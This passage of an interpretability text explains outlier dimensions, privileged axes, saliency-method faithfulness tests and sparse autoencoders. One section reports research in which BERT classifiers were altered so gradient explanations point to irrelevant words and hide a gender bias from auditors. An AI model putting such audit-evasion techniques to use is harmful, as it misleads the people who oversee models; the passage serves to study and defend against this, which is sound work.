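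Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1) and the step size is 0.1. Ignoring the sign, Adam's first step is (0.1, 0.1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's first step is again (0.1, 0.1). In the original axes, that step is (0.14, 0), so the second weight would not change. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces this difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient coordinate, because squaring coordinates and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first. Adam's behavior is unaffected only by reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

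Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their combined query and key weights differed by 56%.

The case against Adam needed a direct comparison of optimisers, and Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) made one in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using different optimisers, including their own OrthoAdam, which does Adam's averaging in randomly rotated coordinates and then rotates each step back. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

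| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also rescales each weight's step) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models needed eight times as much training. Models trained with OrthoAdam needed no more training than those trained with Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity, so their low kurtosis is not a side effect of learning less. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues trained a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using an optimiser chosen to avoid privileged axes, and that the usual outliers did not appear.

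Adam isn't the only cause. All the models in the table used a normalisation step with a single scale for the whole vector. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own learned scale, as Llama 2 does, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 381. The models also had a modified softmax that lets an attention head ignore every token. With the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 323. Their other results show that the most extreme values in such models occur at the first token of a text.

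### What outlier dimensions track

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) linked the outlier dimensions to a token's position in the text. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the largest value in every vector they examined, and dimension 77 had the smallest value in 88% of them. The same two dimensions stood out in the vectors that RoBERTa adds to its token embeddings to mark position, and they contributed more than any others to a simple classifier's predictions of position.

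They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without these position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model that had them. But the model without position vectors may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. It could not use word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. In the model with position vectors, the main outlier was now coordinate 81. Luo and colleagues note that different random starting weights lead to different outlier dimensions, so the number 588 means nothing by itself.

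Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied the same two coordinates of RoBERTa, along with coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT. The size of the values in these coordinates correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than it did in random coordinates. Disabling BERT's two outlier coordinates lowered its accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

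One study connects coordinates 77 and 588 with position, and another connects them with frequency. Both may be right, especially since RoBERTa starts every text with the same special token, which is very common and always first. But when Puccetti and colleagues left out special tokens for BERT, the correlation with frequency remained.

In models that write text, the outliers of the last layer affect which token the model predicts next. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined eight such models and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical size across 50,000 passages was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers out of several thousand coordinates. Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outliers to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. When they kept only the outliers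 and set the rest to zero, the model predicted " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

The outliers push towards common tokens even where a common token would be wrong. In contexts where Pythia-12B correctly predicted " States", the outliers still raised the logit of " the" about as much as usual, but the other coordinates outweighed them. Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term that makes frequent words the default. They found this in five of the eight models. In BERT, Puccetti and colleagues had instead found that removing the outliers made the model predict common tokens more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's design or from how each study picked its outliers.

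Kaul and colleagues think that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimiser and correspond to no meaningful feature of the text, because the same coordinates are extreme on every input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives evidence that at least some of them have a function. It studies even more extreme values, which occur only at particular tokens, such as the first one. When small models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, they rebuilt the large values inside it.

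These conclusions are easier to reconcile if we separate why a large value exists from why it sits on one axis. A constant push towards common words is useful to a model, even though it carries almost no information about the particular sentence, and this could explain the large value. The optimiser and the per-coordinate scales could explain why it sits on one axis. In the models trained with OrthoAdam, some of the same push may still be there, spread over many coordinates where kurtosis would not detect it.

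### Ordinary coordinates compared across models

We can't infer much about the thousands of other coordinates from a few outliers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own axes, taken together, are better than random ones. They used 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

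There is no reason to expect coordinate 100 in one model to correspond to coordinate 100 in another, so they first matched the coordinates. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and recorded the residual stream after each layer, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token because its values were large enough to inflate the results. For each coordinate of the second model, they found the coordinate of the first whose values correlated most strongly with its own, positively or negatively. They then measured the correlation of these pairs on sentences they had not used for matching, and averaged the results.

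Next, they rotated the first model's activations at random and repeated the procedure. A rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score should stay the same. Between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. Partial rotations gave scores in between. The best-matched model, at 0.30, was a second Pythia-160M with a different random start, but rotation reduced its score by about as much as it did for the others.

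They repeated the test with recordings of human brain activity in place of the second model. Participants had read the same sentences in a scanner, and they treated each small region of the brain's language areas as a coordinate. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both.

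A third test used properties of language that people can name, including emotional ratings on nearly the same three scales as Osgood's early word vectors.

| Property | Native score minus rotated score | Models in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
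| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The differences are consistent but small. The squared correlations between models correspond to about 7% of the variation with the models' own axes and 6% with random ones. Most of what this method finds on a model's own axes would also turn up on random ones, and a test as coarse as the one Bolukbasi and colleagues ran with annotators could easily miss the rest.

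de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would give the highest score, and tested it on held-out data. It beat the native axes for every model on every target. When they included all the language-responsive parts of the brain in the first experiment, random axes scored 0.037, native axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057, so the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. For the other models and the language properties, the native axes fell much further short of the best rotation.

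A single rotation fitted to all 16 language tasks at once scored within 0.015 of separate rotations fitted to each task, with scores such as 0.782 for grammar and 0.598 for emotional ratings. So one set of axes matches all these properties better than the model's own axes do, and the shortfall of the native axes doesn't come from choosing a separate rotation for each property. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning they are neither arbitrary nor the best available.

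Most of the advantage of native axes develops during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random start and the order of their training data, the average advantage was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Adam might cause this by separately adjusting each weight that connects an MLP neuron to a coordinate of the stream. A coordinate could then get most of its input from a few neurons and take on their meanings.

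### A special axis with several meanings

An axis can match a property better than random directions do and still mix unrelated properties. Suppose a model represents 1,000 independent properties that all vary equally. A coordinate that adds up two of them has a correlation of 0.71 with each (1/√2), while a direction that mixes all 1,000 equally has a correlation of about 0.03 with each (1/√1000). The first coordinate would do very well in the matching test, but we could not tell from a high value which of the two properties was present.

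One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and cars, even though the architecture makes its axis special. De Varda and colleagues say that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning, and that their test shows whether a coordinate carries more information about a target than a random direction does. They also trained simple predictors of each language property on all the coordinates together. The predictors put more of their weight on a few coordinates with native axes than with random axes, but they still needed more than one coordinate.

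The same kind of check can test the claim that a particular coordinate of the residual stream tracks negation. If a search through randomly rotated activations finds an equally good negation coordinate, the model represents negation, but its original axes have no special role in representing it. If the original coordinate does better, the next step is to look for other properties that also change its value.

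## When can a saliency score be trusted?

Saliency scores are reliable for some questions about some models. The gradient reliably measures the effect of a very small change to an embedding. People usually want to know something else, such as whether the model would change its answer if a particular word were removed. For such questions, saliency scores sometimes do no better than random scores.

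### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

If a heatmap of "I hate the movie" highlights "hate", most readers will accept it, because they would have picked the same word. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The readers' agreement makes the heatmap plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Similarly, a separate component trained to imitate human-written explanations would produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they match the model's reasoning. Where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

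The highlighted "hate" is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model depends on the word, because the method may tend to highlight emotional words in any model. Researchers have developed several tests that don't rely on whether the highlighted words look right.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps for image models change in this way. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, so the networks learned nothing about which labels correctly describe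 which images.

The gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture with random weights as with trained ones. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", so nobody had noticed the problem by looking at the pictures.

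With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible bird to the multiplication by the input. A pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient is, so shapes from the photograph remain in the saliency map. Something similar could happen with text, since a token whose embedding has a large norm can get a large product even if the layers above it are random.

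*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. A failure may therefore partly reflect the choice of images. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a method can respond to the model's weights and still highlight the wrong inputs.

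### Planting a known shortcut

To test whether a method highlights the right words, a researcher needs to know which words the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They invented tokens that never occur in the original texts, such as "#0" and "#1", inserted them into copies of real examples, and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest rule, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

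These rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. For example, some models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". No single word in the phrase is enough to trigger this shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sentences that all contained a shortcut, models trained with it were almost 100% accurate, while models trained without it were 50% accurate, which is chance level. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top (first for single-token rules, in the top two for the others). Each range covers nine combinations of rule and dataset.

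| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient, with signs | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

(LIME hides random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a weighted sum to the results.)

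The L2 norm was the best choice for BERT, although it only measures sensitivity. On the LSTM, it typically found one of the two tokens in a two-token shortcut and missed the other. Gradient times input did badly on BERT and well on the LSTM, but even there its score fell from 1.00 for single tokens in long film reviews to 0.35 when the token mattered only alongside another token, so testing only the simplest rule would have been misleading.

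Small choices, such as the baseline, also mattered. For the word-order rule in short reviews, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.71 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. All their tasks used English text and had two classes, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a current chat model.

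### Gradients that someone has manipulated

An auditor may not be able to trust gradient-based saliency scores if the model's developer has something to hide. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT classifiers so that the gradients pointed to irrelevant words while the predictions stayed nearly the same. The altered classifiers agreed with the originals on 99% of examples in sentiment classification and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

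The first word of the text had the highest gradient-based score in 8% of cases in the original sentiment classifier and 99.5% in the altered one. In another altered version, common words such as "the" had the highest score in 97% of cases, up from 14%.

A simple function shows why nearly identical outputs can have very different gradients:

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x)

The value of f(x) is always within 0.001 of x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Integrated gradients average the slope, so the swings mostly cancel. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the attribution is within 0.001 of 3.

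Manipulating the sentiment classifier had little effect on integrated gradients, which ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of cases before the manipulation and 2.8% after. However, when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients, the figure rose to 48%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to hide a gender bias in a classifier that distinguished surgeons' biographies from physicians'. They trained it on data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. Under the gradient method, gendered pronouns received 15% more attribution than the average token before the manipulation and 56% less after it. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns more than average. They recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Their result shows that someone can deliberately make gradients misleading, but it is not evidence that ordinary training does so.

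### What a complete attribution leaves open

The averaging that protects integrated gradients also hides what the model does close to the input. Suppose a model has one input with a value of 2, and the baseline is 0. The three functions below are all 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients give the input a score of 1 for all three.

| Function | Attribution | Slope at 2 | Effect of a slight increase |
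|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 1 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| x up to 1, then constant | 1 | 0 | No change |
| 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 | Score falls |

A positive attribution therefore doesn't tell us whether raising the input would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, both meet these conditions.

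The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better than random guessing at distinguishing any two candidate behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling.

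The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might be more regular. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. None of the experiments used text.

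Saliency methods can still answer several questions. Complete and linear methods give the right answer if the model is linear, and the gradient does if the change is small enough. Integrated gradients also describe the difference from the baseline, which is 1 for all three functions in the table.

To test how larger changes affect the output, a researcher can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels where a watermark might appear. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, a researcher with about 20,000 runs has a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

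### Deleting words and keeping words

The usual way to alter a text input is to remove words. A comprehensiveness test removes the words with the highest scores and measures how much the prediction weakens. A sufficiency test keeps only those words and measures how much of the prediction remains. If "hate" has the highest score in "I hate the movie", the first test runs the model on "I the movie" and the second on "hate".

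Text like "I the movie" is rare in training data, so the prediction might weaken because the evidence of dislike is gone or because the sentence is broken. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way.

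One remedy is to train the model on incomplete text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa to classify texts with some tokens masked. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* trains Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to restore masked tokens from the start of its training. On standard benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

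*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes an existing model before testing explanations of it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model people are using. They leave the model unchanged and replace the removed words with words from other texts, avoiding words that give away the label. This keeps the text at its normal length but still doesn't produce normal sentences.

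### Different ways of removing words

Basu and Chakraborty compared this replacement method with deletion. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and gives empty text 0.50. Suppose an explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else lowers the score to 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the effect. Filling the gaps with random words instead, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", lowers the score to 0.61, so the two words preserve only 39%.

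They then repeat the test with 50 random word sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets it beats, which in this example is 92% under deletion and 68% under replacement.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They scored words by gradients and by attention weights averaged over all heads and layers. For attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. But on long film reviews, the same model's win rate was higher under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very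 little normal text.

Under deletion, explanations had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 cases, mostly when they came from gradients. Some of these win rates were so close to 50% that "no better than random" is a fairer description than "worse than random". In the clearest failures, gradients gave higher scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence than to words like "gorgeous".

The comparison with random words matters because removing almost anything can damage a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty also tested explanations that rank the steps in a model's written reasoning. In one sentiment test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the comprehensiveness score looked excellent at 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%.

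They also checked whether plausible explanations tended to be faithful. For three of the models, they measured how much the highest-scoring words overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons for the answer. This overlap barely correlated with the win rate (an absolute correlation below 0.04). Samples of about 400 examples could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

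One recommendation is to report results for at least two ways of removing words. If the results agree, they are better evidence than either result alone, though deleting and replacing words both produce odd text and could mislead in the same direction.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score and set the embeddings of the other words to zero. This avoids a fixed cut-off, such as the top 20% of words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more of the text.

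For example, suppose one method gives the words of "I hate the movie" scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, and a second method gives the squares of these scores, 0.04, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16. Both methods rank the words in the same order. But if each word is kept with a probability equal to its score, the first method keeps 1.6 words on average and the second keeps only 0.88.

On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient-based methods kept about 20. As a result, random scores did better on sufficiency than every established method tested.

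Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average score matches a target. In the example, raising the second method's scores to the power of 1/2 turns them into the first method's scores, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% of the text.

With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama 3.1 and Mistral, as they should. No method was clearly best. Most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the seven established methods on Llama. A method that Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper had the best average, though its lead on Mistral was very small.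 They acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings still differs from anything a model normally receives.

### Influence that passes through generated text

A chat model often writes several sentences before it gives its answer, and each new token can depend on the ones it has already written. Suppose we ask a model to explain and then name the sentiment of "I hate the movie", and it answers, "The writer dislikes the film, so the sentiment is negative." The word "negative" may depend mostly on "dislikes", which the model wrote itself. A method that only adds up the direct influence of the prompt could give "hate" no credit.

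*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz apply an existing attribution method to every token the model writes, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the influences on each token add up to 1. They then multiply the influences along each path back to the prompt and add up the products.

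In our example, suppose "negative" gets 0.8 of its influence from "dislikes" and 0.2 from "movie", and "dislikes" gets 0.9 from "hate" and 0.1 from "movie". The total for "hate" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the total for "movie" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If we counted only direct influence, "movie" would get 0.2 and "hate" would get 0.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scoring whole sentences to save time. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. Their graphs did better than direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, although the best average score was only 0.635 out of 1. The measure also assumes that a model uses all the relevant sentences about equally, which may not be true.

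In deletion tests on arithmetic, fact retrieval and long questions, the graphs did better than direct influence in every comparison in the main results. Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences by replacing them with markers that normally end a text, so the models were again working with unfamiliar input. They did not test random rankings or another way of removing sentences.

The graphs also leave out any influence a word had against the answer, because the method sets negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the totals unstable, since they can cancel or change sign repeatedly along a path. They present the graph as a simplified way to trace influence between tokens, not as a direct description of the model's computation.

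## How are features found when no single unit carries them?

A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably has to represent far more properties than that. It can represent more if the directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 (1/√4096), so many more than 4,096 can fit with little overlap. A property represented this way has no coordinate or neuron of its own, so researchers have to search for its direction.

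### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network uses superposition, that is, when it stores more features than it has dimensions. The input is a list x of five numbers, which are the features by definition. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into two numbers, h, and then tries to recover all five:

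h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W holds a two-dimensional direction for each feature, so h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's value. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

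When all five features are always present, the network represents the two most important ones as directions at right angles and doesn't represent the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

We can calculate the error the pentagon arrangement introduces. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every constant is −0.45. The table shows the network's output when every feature present has a value of 1.

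| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reproduces a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two neighbouring features occur together, it outputs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 occur together, it outputs neither, and instead outputs feature 2, which was not in the input. But if each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to these errors.

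The ReLU is essential. When feature 1 occurs alone, its dot products are 0.45 with its two neighbours and −1.17 with the other two features. The constant cancels the 0.45, and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU, and it stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear how much of its findings carry over to real networks. The toy model proves that superposition can happen, but its designers chose the features in advance, whereas in a real model we have to find them.

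### A direction for a known property

A feature is easiest to find when we know which property to look for. Elhage and colleagues mention the example of a gender direction, which a researcher can get by subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man". In the two-number model, subtracting "love" from "hate" gives (3, 4) − (−3, −4) = (6, 8), and scaling this to length 1 gives the dislike direction, (0.6, 0.8).

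With whole texts, a researcher can subtract the average activation on many positive texts from the average on many negative ones. This difference of means cancels whatever is equally common in both groups but keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to sentiment. Suppose all the negative texts are about movies and none of the positive ones are. The negative activations might then average (7, 1) and the positive ones (−3, −4). The difference is (10, 5), which is 10 along the dislike direction and 5 along the movie direction. A dislike detector that used this difference would score neutral sentences about movies too high.

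A linear probe finds a direction by training a classifier on the activations:

probability of dislike = sigmoid(w · h + b)

A probe is the same kind of classifier as the movie-review one at the start, but its inputs are activations instead of hand-made features. Training sets the weights w, which define a direction. Unlike a difference of means, a probe can give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

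High accuracy shows that the probe can predict the labels from the activations. It doesn't show that the probe detects dislike rather than something that happens to go with it in the data, such as films, or that the model uses the information. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, but " hate" and " love" still produce different activations in it, so a probe could easily tell them apart.

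A probe's accuracy on its training examples is even weaker evidence of a feature. A probe on 4,096 coordinates can almost always fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples, including labels from coin flips. A researcher therefore needs to test the probe on new examples, and can repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to measure the accuracy expected by chance.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means can only find properties that someone thought to label. If each activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a large set, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search for such a set without labels.

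Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. The language model stays fixed, and the SAE trains on activations from one place in it, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The encoder computes a strength for every latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector and eᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector:

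x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE toward having few latents active at once, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise halve every strength, double the length of every direction, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

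Suppose an SAE for the two-number model has three latents, with directions for dislike (0.6, 0.8), liking (−0.6, −0.8) and movies (0.8, −0.6). It needs separate latents for dislike and liking because a strength can't be negative. If the encoder uses the same directions, the activation (7, 1) at " movie" in "I hate the movie" gives strengths of 5, 0 and 5. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives exactly (7, 1), so there is no error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (5 + 0 + 5) = 1.

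Researchers have since developed several variants. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of its latents.

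The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. Training does not measure whether a latent has a clear meaning or whether later layers read from its direction.

### Labels for thousands of latents

To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most. Large SAEs have far too many latents for this, so researchers usually have a language model read each latent's top passages and write a short description. A second model, or the same one in a new session, then uses the description to predict which unseen passages activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

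The scores are easy to misread. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that a low score could come from a latent with no clear meaning or from a badly written description. A vague description can also score high if the passages that don't activate the latent are random web text. For a latent that responds only to harsh film reviews, the label "film reviews" would still pick out most of the activating passages.

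A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly might not fit passages that activate it weakly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the small model Pythia-70M, therefore also scored its labels on randomly chosen fragments, and concluded that the high scores did not come only from the strongest activations.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

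In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained an SAE to split the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Some latents responded to easily recognised kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

Templeton and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of three sizes on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

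| Latents | Dead | Remaining latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to more abstract things, such as sarcasm or errors in code.

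To test whether such labels were specific, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages matched the labels of four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings. They also steered the model with some latents, which is a separate kind of evidence. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether it captured the model's computation.

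### Latents that split, and latents that miss their own examples

Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE has to be to have a latent for it. A larger SAE may also have several narrower latents where a smaller one has a single latent, which researchers call feature splitting.

The sparsity penalty can cause splitting by itself. In the three-latent SAE, the activation (7, 1) needs two latents with a strength of 5 each, for a loss of 1. A fourth latent that points straight along (7, 1) could reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 7.07, for a loss of 0.71. If "disliked film" is a common combination and the SAE has a latent to spare, training will favour a latent for it, even though the model represents the two properties separately. We therefore can't count a model's features by counting latents. (Whether there is a single correct count at all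 is a question we met when discussing definitions.)

A similar saving causes absorption, in which other latents take over part of a concept from the latent that should represent it. Suppose the token " hate" always produces one unit along a dislike direction and one unit along a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Two latents would need a total strength of 2, but a single "hate" latent along the diagonal needs only 1.41. The general dislike latent can then be inactive on " hate" while still activating on "awful" and "loathe". The passages that activate it most would all fit the label "dislike", but anyone who used it to find hostile reviews would miss obvious ones that rely on the word "hate".

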